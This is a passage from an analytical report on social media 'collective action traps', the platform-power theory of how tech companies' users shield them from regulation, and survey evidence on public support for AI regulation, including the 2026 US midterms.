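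Campaigners already use this argument. According to NYU Stern, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the researcher Zach Rausch call teenagers' social media use a "collective action trap" and conclude that only measures that cover a whole population, such as Australia's age limit, can free teenagers from it without isolating them.

Still, a student who chose a month's break for their university might not support a law. The students knew that the researchers would compensate their classmates, which a legislature would not do. Four in ten TikTok users and more than half of Instagram users did not want everyone to leave unless they were paid. Some valued the apps highly and might campaign harder against a ban than students like Ana would for one.

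In their policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), the economists favour rules on features that make things worse for people without an account, and do not recommend banning adults from the platforms. TikTok hides comments from people who are not logged in, for example, and X does not show them full threads. A company can attract users this way without improving its product. Existing users would lose nothing if a regulator banned such features, so their attachment to the product should not prevent a ban on them.

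Some of the economists also founded Nomo, a company that organises group breaks from social media. They disclose this in the brief, but it gives them a commercial interest in the idea that people want to leave together.

### How far to trust the numbers

Bursztyn and colleagues asked another 272 students about navigation apps such as Google Maps to check whether their questions simply encouraged people to vote against apps. On average, these students wanted $49 to give up the apps on their own and $17 for everyone to give them up, so they were not in a trap. But 26% of the students preferred everyone to go without the apps, even if they weren't paid, while only 5% said in a separate question that they would rather live in a world without such apps.

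It is hard to believe that a quarter of students want to abolish online maps for a month. Some may have misunderstood the choice, and others may dislike big technology companies or the sight of people staring at phones. Whatever the reason, it probably inflated the figures for TikTok and Instagram too. The gap between the price for leaving alone and the price for everyone leaving was $32 for maps and $53 for Instagram, so perhaps only $21 of Instagram's gap is specific to social media. TikTok's gap was $79, which leaves $47 by the same subtraction.

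When asked in a plain survey question whether they would prefer a world without the app, 57% of Instagram users and 33% of TikTok users said yes. This reverses the ranking from the payment experiment, in which TikTok looked like the worse trap. No single percentage is reliable on its own, but by every measure about a third or more of users would prefer that the app did not exist.

Students who took part may also have been less attached to the platforms than those who refused. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join. Of the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without it. Across both groups, the share is roughly 47% of Instagram users, lower than the 57% among participants but still large.

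Addiction, as well as the fear of being left out, keeps reluctant users on these apps. When the researchers asked users who preferred a world without Instagram why they still used it, 76% mentioned missing out or staying connected. Among the equivalent TikTok users, 40% mentioned those reasons and 33% mentioned addiction. A time limit on their own phone might help someone who can't stop scrolling, but it wouldn't help someone who is afraid of missing out.

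The participants were about 21 on average and mostly women, and they answered during the summer holidays. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that older adults may worry less about missing out. Nearly all the users also had accounts on other platforms, so they could have gathered on Instagram during a month without TikTok. A law covering every platform would take away more, and a permanent law would do so for much longer than the study's four weeks.

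No independent team appears to have published a replication or a critical reply. The closest study is one of 1,200 to 1,500 adolescents that List, Samek and Song (2025) planned in *Adolescent Social Media Use and Welfare*. They intended to ask some students about giving up all social media together with their class, and others about giving it up with their whole school. Their public registry entry, last updated in November 2025, lists no results.

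### Whether AI products can be traps

People can feel forced to use a chatbot to keep up with rivals, even though chatbots lack the network effect that traps people on Instagram. Suppose a professor gives an A to only the best tenth of essays. The first student to use a chatbot may move up in the ranking. Once everyone uses one, the ranking may be much the same as before, but all the students have had less practice at writing, and anyone who gives up the chatbot falls behind.

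Bursztyn and colleagues found hints of such traps in other products that people buy partly to keep up with others. In a survey that asked 500 Americans hypothetical questions, 44% of people who owned luxury brands said they would prefer a world without those brands, and 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year.

Students describe this kind of pressure with AI. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports interviews with people starting careers in software engineering. All eight junior participants described some pressure to use AI, to varying degrees, from sources that included grading curves and classmates' use. One said "not using it is just stupid". In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an elite college, some students said they had started because classmates who used AI were getting better grades. But saving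 time came up most often, in nearly a quarter of responses, and about 12% described AI as a tutor. A student would keep much of the benefit of a tutor even if every classmate had one.

Students may also overestimate how much their rivals misuse AI. In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) found that undergraduates reported far more misuse by their peers than by themselves. Some of that gap may come from students understating their own misuse, but anyone who believes that classmates are cheating has a reason to join in. In the same survey, 92% agreed that AI harms writing. Yet students also valued it for explaining concepts and making practice quizzes, and wanted more of it in their courses, which would be surprising if they wished it did not exist.

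AI can also disadvantage people who avoid it. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) reports interviews with 17 students, 13 of whom said that when they asked classmates for help, the help now often came from AI, whether or not they used AI themselves. One student who avoided AI would ask friends for a push in the right direction and get AI-generated code.

In the experiment nearest to the social media study, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain how much they would pay for a teenager's three-month subscription to a leading AI service. According to Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits*, the parents gave a price for each of four scenarios, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80% of teenagers in their region used AI. Parents would pay more when more teenagers used it.

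The economists see this as competitive pressure, which can spread a technology even when most of the people adopting it would prefer a collective ban. But rising demand alone does not prove competitive pressure, because parents might take other families' subscriptions as a sign that the service works.

Theorists have shown that AI could leave its users worse off as a group. In *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025), people choose between a chatbot and an online forum that becomes more useful as more people use it. Each person who switches to the chatbot makes the forum a little worse for those who remain, and the company's most profitable way of training the chatbot can leave people worse off than if they had only the forum. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which AI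 systems trained on earlier systems' output become less accurate and less varied, although each person still gains by using them. These mathematical models provide little evidence of how many real users would want AI gone.

Hale (2026), in *Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked*, reports that students feel pressured to use AI and that many would ban it if they could. But students give up nothing by saying so. Nobody appears to have offered chatbot users real money to quit on their own and then asked what they would pay for everyone to quit. There is even less evidence about workers. The claim that AI products are collective traps is therefore plausible for some competitive uses but unproven for chatbots as a whole.

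If such traps exist, the people in them may want fairly narrow rules. A return to handwritten exams could free a student who feels forced to use AI for essays, and that student might still want a chatbot to explain statistics the night before an exam. The student has no particular reason to oppose a law requiring companies to test new models, but such a law would not relieve the pressure to use them.

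## How companies turn their users into a political defence

Students who would like Instagram to disappear still open it every day, and a politician who looks only at the number of users may mistake them for supporters of the company. The political scientists Culpepper and Thelen (2020) argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* that politicians' reluctance to annoy users protects some large technology companies from regulation. They call this protection *platform power*.

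### Lobbyists, investment and users

Political scientists usually divide the political influence of business into two kinds. *Instrumental power* comes from influencing politicians directly through lobbying, donations and expert advice. Internet companies spent $50 million on lobbying in the United States in 2017, three times as much as in 2009. *Structural power* comes from governments' need for private investment. A finance minister may drop a tax for fear that firms will build their next factories abroad, even if no firm has threatened to.

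Platform power also depends on what politicians expect, but they fear something other than lost jobs and investment. Google and Facebook employ relatively few people for their size, and Culpepper and Thelen think nobody expected them to stop investing in their platforms because of a new rule.

| Kind of power | What the company has | What a politician fears |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Lobbyists, money and expertise | Losing donations or useful information |
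| Structural | Capital it could invest elsewhere | Lost jobs and growth |
| Platform | Many users who rely on it | Voters who blame the politician for a worse service |

A company can benefit from platform power without doing anything. Suppose a mayor won the last election by 3,000 votes in a city with 60,000 Uber riders. If one rider in 30 switches to the mayor's opponent over a new rule, the mayor loses. The riders may care very little about the rule, but a cautious mayor might never propose it and so never find out.

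Culpepper and Thelen argue that companies such as Amazon are unusual because people both rely on them and like what they do. People also rely on their electricity supplier, but they worry that it will overcharge them and want the state to control its prices. They love Lego but could manage without it. This weakens the claim that dependence alone makes people resist rules, since people who depend on a company they distrust may demand them.

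The evidence that users disliked regulation was weaker than the evidence that they liked the companies. In 2018, 74% of people in an international survey trusted technology businesses to do what is right, more than trusted any other industry. Culpepper and Thelen also cite a Pew survey from that year in which 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online and only 39% wanted the government to do it. But someone can object to officials policing the news and still want stricter rules for Facebook. When Consumer Reports surveyed 3,219 American adults in 2020, 60% supported more government regulation of online platforms. Morning Consult (2022) found less support, with 38% wanting more federal regulation of technology companies, though only 24% thought the companies already faced enough.

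### When the protection fails

Culpepper and Thelen expect platform power to fail when an issue sets users against the company, as when people learn what it does with their private data. They also expect it to fail when an event makes people think more as citizens, who care about effects on society, than as consumers, who care about their own convenience. A row over tax evasion could do this even if the company has treated its customers well.

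Culpepper and Thelen doubt that customers will campaign about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, because those conditions help the company deliver parcels quickly and cheaply. Customers who object have to admit that they benefit.

The idea that people have separate consumer and citizen identities draws on *priming* experiments, in which researchers get people to think about one part of their lives before asking their opinions. Naoi and Kume (2015), in *Workers or Consumers?*, ran one in Japan during a recession. People primed to think as consumers were more favourable to free trade, by up to 9% according to Culpepper and Thelen. The change came mainly from people with insecure jobs.

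An earlier article by the same researchers gives less support. They surveyed 1,200 Japanese adults online in December 2008, first showing some of them photographs meant to evoke either work or shopping (*It's Projection, Stupid*, Chicago Policy Review, 2012). Naoi and Kume (2011) report that the shopping photographs had no systematic effect on attitudes to food imports, while the work photographs increased opposition to them.

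Both articles compare consumers with workers, and a worker who fears for a job is also thinking of personal interests. Culpepper and Thelen cite one experiment that did compare consumers with citizens, by the psychologist Monika Bauer and colleagues in 2012. People cued to think as consumers were less trusting and felt less responsible for a shared resource. The researchers didn't ask about rules on technology companies in any of these experiments. The results make it plausible that a campaign could change how people think about Uber, but they don't show that any campaign has done so.

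### Uber and Airbnb

Taxi companies fought Uber almost everywhere it went. In American cities, Uber presented the dispute as a choice between innovation and a taxi monopoly that served passengers badly. When a city proposed a rule that Uber disliked, the company often added a button to its app that let riders send an objection to the city government.

In Denmark, taxi companies said that Uber was cheap partly because its drivers evaded tax. The country's largest union, 3F, took up the issue and paid for comic videos about an Uber enthusiast called Poul Uberman, whose colleagues and mother-in-law tell him that the service is undermining the welfare state. The videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber left Denmark in 2017, after a new law required taximeters and seat sensors in its drivers' cars.

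Culpepper and Thelen conclude that the union persuaded Danes to think as taxpayers. But Denmark also has much stronger unions than the United States. Thelen told the political science site Good Authority that consumers in countries with strong unions are often union members themselves. The unions might have beaten Uber through their members and their influence on political parties, even if the videos had changed nobody's mind.

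Comparing Uber with Airbnb avoids this problem, because both companies operated in the same American cities. Most of Uber's riders could vote where they used the service, while most of Airbnb's guests lived somewhere else. In New York, hotel unions, tenants and campaigners for affordable housing formed a coalition, Share Better, that ran a $3 million campaign against Airbnb. The company rallied its hosts, who lived in the city, but its far more numerous guests were no threat to local politicians. Mayors in several countries have regulated Airbnb more strictly than Uber, as one would expect if politicians care about users mainly as voters.

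Another possible reason for the difference is that Airbnb had opponents with much to lose, because a local family cannot live in a flat rented to tourists. Uber's main opponents were taxi firms and their drivers.

Airbnb also took its case to the European Commission, the EU's executive, where it could claim to speak for travellers across Europe. The Commission issued interpretations of EU law that let platforms withhold data from cities. A representative of the consumer group ANEC complained that officials often treated Airbnb as the voice of consumers. Commissioners do not stand for election, so fear of losing votes cannot fully explain their response. Airbnb's popularity may have made its lobbyists more credible.

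### Amazon's taxes and Facebook's free internet

Until states changed their rules, Americans could often buy from Amazon without paying sales tax, because a 1992 Supreme Court ruling let a state collect it only from retailers with a physical presence there. After the financial crisis, California passed a law to tax more online sales. Amazon spent millions of dollars campaigning to overturn the law by referendum, then stopped when legislators agreed to delay collection for a year.

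Amazon's customers had an obvious interest in avoiding the tax, yet the company called its campaign "More Jobs Not Taxes". This appealed to voters' fear of unemployment, which is closer to structural power. In New York, a similar law was decided in the courts, where judges had less reason than legislators to worry about shoppers. The state's highest court upheld the tax, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

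Facebook lost a similar contest in India. In 2015 it offered Indians a free, stripped-down version of its app, later called Free Basics, with access to selected other services. Opponents, many of them young technology workers, said this violated *net neutrality*, the principle that internet providers should treat all websites alike. Facebook spent $45 million on publicity, and both sides urged the public to write to the telecommunications regulator. The regulator accused Facebook of turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against Free Basics in February 2016.

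Culpepper and Thelen take the Free Basics case as an example of an independent regulator resisting pressure that might have worked on elected politicians. But Free Basics was also new and few Indians relied on it yet, so the regulator may have prevailed only because the company could not draw much support from users.

### Snowden and European privacy law

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that American and British intelligence agencies had been collecting data through companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple. The European Parliament was already debating a privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Newspaper coverage of internet privacy rose sharply, and the Parliament strengthened the law considerably.

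The timing fits Culpepper and Thelen's theory well. When users discovered that the companies had exposed them to surveillance, their interests no longer seemed to match the companies'. But before the revelations, the main threat to the law was lobbying. Culpepper told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that Google had more lobbyists working on the bill than the European Commission had staff, and that they had been filling it with loopholes. Few voters were paying attention, so legislators had little reason to fear them. Public anger seems to have overcome the companies' instrumental power, but this doesn't show that users' loyalty had been protecting the companies.

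The same revelations had little effect on privacy law in the United States. Europe was already debating a bill, while the Obama administration took much longer to produce one. By then, Culpepper said, officials were trying to repair relations with technology companies, and consultation had weakened the proposal so much that privacy campaigners disliked it too. Anger about a company may achieve little unless a bill has already been drafted.

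### Proposition 22

A 2019 California law made it harder for companies to classify workers as independent contractors, who lack many of an employee's rights. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt their drivers. They spent about $200 million on the campaign, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, who were mainly labour unions. Uber threatened to stop operating in the state and used its app to promote the measure. About 59% of voters approved it in November 2020, and California's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

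The result suggests that politicians were right to be wary of challenging Uber, since a clear majority sided with it against a law their own representatives had passed. However, the companies used every kind of influence at once. Their spending was instrumental power, and their threat to leave combined structural and platform power, because drivers would have lost their work and riders their service. The measure also promised drivers minimum earnings and help with health insurance, so some people may have voted for it out of concern for drivers, and the result doesn't show how many voted to protect their cheap rides.

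### What happens when an app asks its users to complain

Most of these campaigns are *active mobilisation*, in which a company prompts its users to contact officials or vote a certain way. TikTok did this in 2024, when Congress was considering a law to force its sale. In *passive deference*, officials hold back on their own because they expect users to be angry. Evidence of one is poor evidence of the other. If a company has to message its users about a bill, someone has already proposed it despite the risk of angering them.

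*By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) is the best test of active mobilisation. It covers all 50 American states from 2012 to 2019, when Uber and Lyft were seeking state laws that would make their services legal. For each state and year, it records whether the companies had asked users to sign petitions and what share of the state's registered lobbyists worked for them. It also counts how many of four safety rules the state had adopted, all of which the companies opposed. The rules were fingerprint checks on drivers, an extra commercial licence, vehicle inspections by an outside party, and more insurance than the industry had agreed to.

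| Company's tactic | Legalisation | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Asking users to sign petitions | More than four times as likely | Over 75% more |
| A typical increase in lobbying (one standard deviation) | Almost 50% more likely | 20% fewer |

Riders wanted Uber to be legal, but many also wanted it to be safe. In a 2016 survey, 76% of respondents thought that insurance, driver registration and identification plates were essential for public safety. Uber's campaigns encouraging riders to write to legislators may have drawn attention to both wishes. In about half the campaigns, users could add their own words to the message, and only these campaigns were associated with significantly stricter safety rules. Some riders may have used the opportunity to ask for protection, but Wen and colleagues could not read the messages. The difference between the two kinds of campaign could also be due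 to chance, because the estimates are imprecise.

The companies chose where to campaign, and may have picked places where legislators were already worried about safety. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this by using protests by Airbnb hosts to predict where Uber would mobilise its riders. They accept that the fortunes of the two industries may be linked, and do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They found that the number of signatures on a petition made no clear difference, but their signature records were unreliable.

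Uber seems to have preferred lobbying to petitions in the end. Its petition campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, but it kept hiring lobbyists and had 370 of them in 44 states in 2016. Wen and colleagues suggest that so-called platform power may come more from behind-the-scenes lobbying than from mobilising the public.

### Objections to the theory

Culpepper and Thelen chose their cases to illustrate the theory, and say that platform companies were too new for a systematic test. A fair test would start with a list of proposed rules and predict which ones users would mind. Without such predictions, the theory can explain almost any result, since a win for Uber can be attributed to people thinking as consumers and a loss to people thinking as citizens. In Denmark, Uber's loss is the main evidence that Danes' views of themselves changed, because nobody appears to have measured whether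 they did.

Passive deference is even harder to test, because it occurs when legislators don't write a bill at all. Researchers could interview legislative staff, or show legislators hypothetical proposals that differ only in how popular the affected product is. The cases in the 2020 article include no such test, although passive deference is the most original part of the theory.

Yates (2025), in *The Practices of Platform Power*, disputes that any of this is new. American companies have long organised customers and other supporters to lobby for them, and specialist consultants spread the practice in the 1980s. Tobacco firms, for example, mobilised smokers and bar owners. Yates accepts that platforms have improved these methods with their user data, but finds that they have succeeded only partly. This objection applies more to active mobilisation than to passive deference, which needs no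 campaign.

Kausche and Weiss (2024) question how much users matter. *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* follows Google and Meta's efforts from 2020 to 2022 to influence the Digital Services Act, an EU law on how platforms handle illegal and harmful content. Kausche and Weiss argue that the companies succeeded mainly by dealing directly with officials, who needed them to carry out the rules. The companies persuaded legislators to speak of platforms' "responsibility" and drop the idea of making them liable. Kausche and Weiss still use the term "platform power", but they attribute that power to the companies' control of essential services. They present their account as adding to the explanation based on consumers' support.

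Culpepper, by contrast, told Grossmann that the Digital Services Act was a serious setback for the companies. Experts can hardly agree on why a company won when they disagree about whether it did.

### Scandals and lasting rules

Culpepper and Thelen think public anger can defeat a platform company, but they doubt that unorganised consumers can restrain one for long, because people forget while the company keeps its lobbyists. They expect courts and competition authorities to impose more lasting limits because these bodies face less pressure from users.

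Culpepper has since studied public anger with the political scientist Taeku Lee. *Billionaire Backlash* (Culpepper and Lee, 2026) draws on surveys of nearly 70,000 people in six countries. Some of the surveys included experiments with real news stories. Lee told Grossmann that people who read about a corporate scandal consistently became more supportive of regulation. Stories that focused on individual victims had about the same effect as stories that only described what the company had done.

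These experiments are better evidence than the Japanese ones that news about companies can change what people want from government. But an event that makes people think as citizens can still leave them divided over what the government should do. Stories that the oil company Exxon had understood climate change decades ago increased support for climate rules among Europeans and American Democrats, but not among Republicans. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Americans of both parties agreed that its founder was a fraud, but left-leaning media blamed weak regulation and right-leaning media blamed his character.

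### What the theory predicts for AI companies

A company has platform power only if many voters both rely on its product and like it. Chatbot makers may therefore have less political protection than one would expect from their billion users, because many voters do not use chatbots and the typical user would give them up for a small sum. If people come to rely on chatbots as they do on search engines, politicians will probably become more cautious about regulating them.

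Even then, platform power should do little to stop rules that require safety tests or disclosure, since Culpepper and Thelen accept that users have no reason to oppose a rule that leaves a product just as convenient. Companies that spend heavily on data centres may have another defence against these rules, because politicians can fear losing that investment. This fear gives AI companies a structural power that Culpepper and Thelen did not see in Google or Facebook.

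An AI company at risk of losing a popular product will probably be tempted to ask its users for help, especially where they can vote for the officials involved. If chatbot users resemble Uber's riders, many will defend the product and ask for safeguards in the same message.

Users' political protection of a company should weaken if they learn that it has misused their private conversations, or if AI causes harm that people see as a national problem. In *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (Kempf, 2026), Culpepper suggested job losses, a financial crash that damages retirement savings, and an AI-assisted attack on hospitals as examples of such harm. Any of these could produce strong demand for rules if voters of different parties blame the same people. But Culpepper and Thelen's account implies that the rules most likely to last would come from courts and independent regulators,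 who have less to fear from a chatbot's users at the next election.

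## Whether people who use AI oppose rules on it

Pollsters have asked chatbot users what they think of regulation, so politicians who hold back for fear of annoying them don't have to guess. If attachment to AI makes people resist rules, the heaviest users should want regulation least.

The most direct test is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026. It asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and how often participants had used AI in the past month.

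| Use of AI in the past month | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Once to a few times | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Many times or almost every day | 63% | 29% | 6% |
| All adults | 68% | 22% | 8% |

Nearly two-thirds of heavy users thought the government had done too little, eight points below the share of non-users who thought so. That gap could be due to chance, because the sample included only 253 non-users. But in an earlier round of the survey, in February and March, the share was ten points lower among heavy users than among light users, so there is probably a small real difference. The difference arises because heavy users are more content with the existing rules. In both rounds, they were also less likely than non-users to say that the government had done too much.

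Party made much more difference than use. Eighty percent of Democrats said the government had done too little, compared with 58% of Republicans.

In the summer round, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 9% of non-users. But 69% of heavy users also expected it to harm personal privacy and data security, almost the same share as among non-users.

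People who distrust AI may avoid using it, so these comparisons don't show how using AI affects a person's opinions. But that avoidance should widen the gap between users and non-users, and the gap is still small.

Frequency of use is also an imperfect measure of attachment, since someone may use a chatbot all day because an employer insists on it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer because it reports separately on people who say they love AI. The October poll, by a progressive polling project, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Among frequent users, 62% wanted more, as did 57% of those who said they love AI.

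However, Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that daily users preferred a chief executive to Congress for governing AI, by 44% to 34%, while the public leaned towards Congress, with 40% unsure. Daily users may therefore want more rules but doubt that Congress is the right body to write them.

The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. When Navigator Research let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, more than chose any other body. A voter who wants regulation in general can easily dislike the agency a particular bill would put in charge.

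### How much the wording matters

Support for AI rules is highest when a poll question mentions no tradeoff, as in these two examples. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies in September 2026. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

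Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on an August 2026 survey in which people chose between strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Fifty-nine percent chose strict regulation, and 25% chose minimal regulation. The 59% is a solid majority, though well below 86%.

Support for rules also depends on which downside people are asked to accept. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll from September 2026 in which people were split on whether the United States should slow down if it might fall behind other countries. In the same poll, 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI could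 destroy humanity.

The drawback of regulation that divided Americans was losing a race with China. That has little to do with anyone's attachment to a chatbot, but it gives opponents of regulation an argument that works on people who have never used one.

The answers to these questions are good evidence that users do not object to regulation in general. But none of the questions mentioned the drawbacks that would matter most to users, such as a chatbot refusing more requests or a feature disappearing, so the answers are a poor guide to how users would react to a rule that spoiled something they liked.

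### Which rules people prefer in seven countries

Survey questions about "regulation" also leave people to imagine very different laws. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tried to find out which kinds of rules people want. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, and published the results in July 2026.

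They first asked how strongly people agreed that AI "requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The average was 5.28. It was highest in China (5.59) and Britain (5.54), slightly lower in the United States (5.40) and lowest in India (4.77). Small differences between countries mean little, because people in some countries give higher ratings to everything.

Next came a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. Each package had three features:

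- its purpose, which was either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation
- its author, either government authorities or technology firms
- its level, either national or international

Each participant compared nine pairs of packages, three about AI at work, three about policing and three about warfare.

The participants judged 256,302 packages in all. They chose safety packages about 56% of the time and innovation packages about 44%. If purpose made no difference, they would have chosen each half the time. We can't tell from a single choice which feature mattered, because someone who picks safety rules written by firms at the national level over innovation rules written by governments at the international level may care about safety or may simply dislike international rules. But safety appeared about equally often alongside every other feature, so the influence of the other features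 cancels out across all the choices.

That 12-point gap was about four times the size of the gaps for the other two features. On average, people slightly preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones. The most popular combination was safety rules written by governments at the international level. The least popular was innovation rules written by firms at the national level, which Lundgren and Tallberg consider close to the current American approach.

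Participants in all seven countries leaned towards safety, although in China the preference was too weak to rule out chance. Countries differed more on the other features. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

Older, richer and better-educated people were more likely to agree that AI requires regulation, as were people who saw it as a risk. Political ideology and trust in government or technology firms made no clear difference. Lundgren and Tallberg did not include use of AI among their predictors, but they did include knowledge of it. People who answered all three factual questions about AI correctly were more supportive of regulation than people who got at least one wrong, which counts against the view that demand for rules comes mainly from people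 unfamiliar with the technology.

About 39% of participants failed an attention check, but excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger, so careless answers did not create the result. A bigger problem is that participants liked almost everything, giving above-neutral average ratings even to packages that aimed to promote innovation or let technology firms write the rules. No package would have required participants to give anything up, and rules on policing and warfare would hardly affect the chatbot on someone's phone.

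Finding AI useful may affect how people see its risks more than whether they want laws on it. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. Its questions included whether AI would make everyday life easier, whether it might become uncontrollable, and whether there should be legal requirements for it. The researchers used the answers to build a *Bayesian network*, a diagram showing which answers help to predict which others.

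People's engagement with AI and their optimism about technology were linked to how they saw its risks and benefits. Support for legal requirements was more closely linked to their politics and to whether they thought the EU's planned AI law was adequate. The researchers had decided in advance which way some of these links could run, so the diagram does not prove cause and effect. The survey also took place only seven months after ChatGPT's release and measured interest in AI rather than how much people used it.

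### Opinion on social media

Americans have become more willing to let the government restrict false information online. In 2018, Pew found that 39% supported this. When it repeated the question, support rose to 48% in 2021 and 55% in 2023, then slipped to 51% in 2025. In the 2025 survey, 60% wanted technology companies to act against false information.

In these questions, people do have to choose between restricting false information and protecting freedom of information. About half of Americans now choose the restrictions. In 2018 most did not, which fits the idea that legislators had some reason to be cautious then. But people were weighing a loss of free speech rather than limits on their use of Facebook.

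Rules for children show more clearly what users think of limits on their own access. In 2023 Pew asked adults and teenagers aged 13 to 17 about three proposals.

| Proposal for social media | Adults in favour | Teenagers in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Parents must consent before a minor opens an account | 81% | 46% |
| Users must verify their age | 71% | 56% |
| Minors may spend only a limited time on the platforms | 69% | 34% |

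Teenagers were far less keen than adults on the two proposals that would most restrict them. This is the best survey evidence for the premise that users resist rules, but it also shows that the resistance can be narrow, since most teenagers accepted age checks. Adults, who can vote, were strongly in favour.

Nobody seems to have asked heavy chatbot users whether they would accept similar proposals, such as stricter limits on flattery or emotional conversation. Some of those who wanted GPT-4o back would probably say no, but they could still be among the 63% of heavy users who think the government has done too little.

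### Why popular rules can still fail

Legislators have reason to care how many people would change their vote over a rule, and that number can be very different from the number who like the rule. Political scientists use the word *salience* for how much an issue weighs with voters when they decide how to vote.

Suppose 70% of voters in a district favour a rule and 30% oppose it. One in 50 supporters would change their vote over it, as would one in ten opponents. A legislator who backs the rule could gain at most 1.4% of the electorate and lose up to 3%. Opposing the rule would be safer, even though more than twice as many voters favour it as oppose it.

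Gun control is the usual American example of an angry minority blocking rules that most people support. Surveys show little sign of a large minority of AI users who are angry about regulation, and even most people who love AI want more regulation. The more likely problem is that supporters of regulation care too little about it to reward anyone for it.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper argued that companies usually get their way on issues that voters ignore, because officials depend on the companies' lobbyists and expertise for those issues. This dependence could lead a legislator to neglect a popular rule even without any fear of angering users.

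More people now see AI as a political priority. Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Only 7% included AI in December 2025, but 21% did in October 2026, about as many as chose crime or taxes. Inflation and the cost of living were chosen by 61%.

Voters also had no settled view of which party was better on AI, which made it hard for them to reward either one. Three polls in September 2026 produced three different results. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Two weeks later, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported a Democratic lead of 42% to 29% among registered voters.

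The third poll, by AP-NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and found almost equal trust in the two parties on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Wording explains part of the difference from the Quinnipiac poll, which recorded that respondents saw no difference between the parties only if they volunteered that answer, as 13% did.

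### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The midterm elections in November 2026 were the first real test of whether AI changes votes, and the evidence looks contradictory at first.

In a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But in exit polls, over half of voters called data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, a major factor (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

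Both could be right, because many things can be major factors in a person's vote but only a few can drive it. CBS News also found that data centres were not voters' most important issue.

Large majorities of voters opposed a data centre in their community, and most of those opponents voted for Democrats. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping the party win control of Congress, while campaign groups that favoured AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. The exit polls cannot show how many people switched parties. Democrats were already more hostile to data centres than Republicans in the Annenberg survey. Most Republican voters also opposed a local data centre but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

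The clearest results came from votes on the issue itself. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills. These places are probably not typical, because somebody there had already cared enough to force a vote. But the results show that a popular view can become law when people can vote on it directly rather than through a candidate.

Opposing a data centre is different from wanting safety rules for chatbots. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centres as a convenient proxy for larger debates about the future, including the power of technology billionaires. Data centres also have visible local drawbacks, such as the land they take up, and people who block one nearby can keep using ChatGPT. In the Annenberg survey, 60% of heavy AI users opposed new data centres in their area, compared with 64% of non-users.

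Public anger about AI in 2026 was real, but it didn't clearly translate into support for any particular safety law. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said that voters weren't angry about one specific thing AI had done, but felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control. In Cygnal's poll, people who had barely considered AI when voting still wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies.

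### What politicians think voters want

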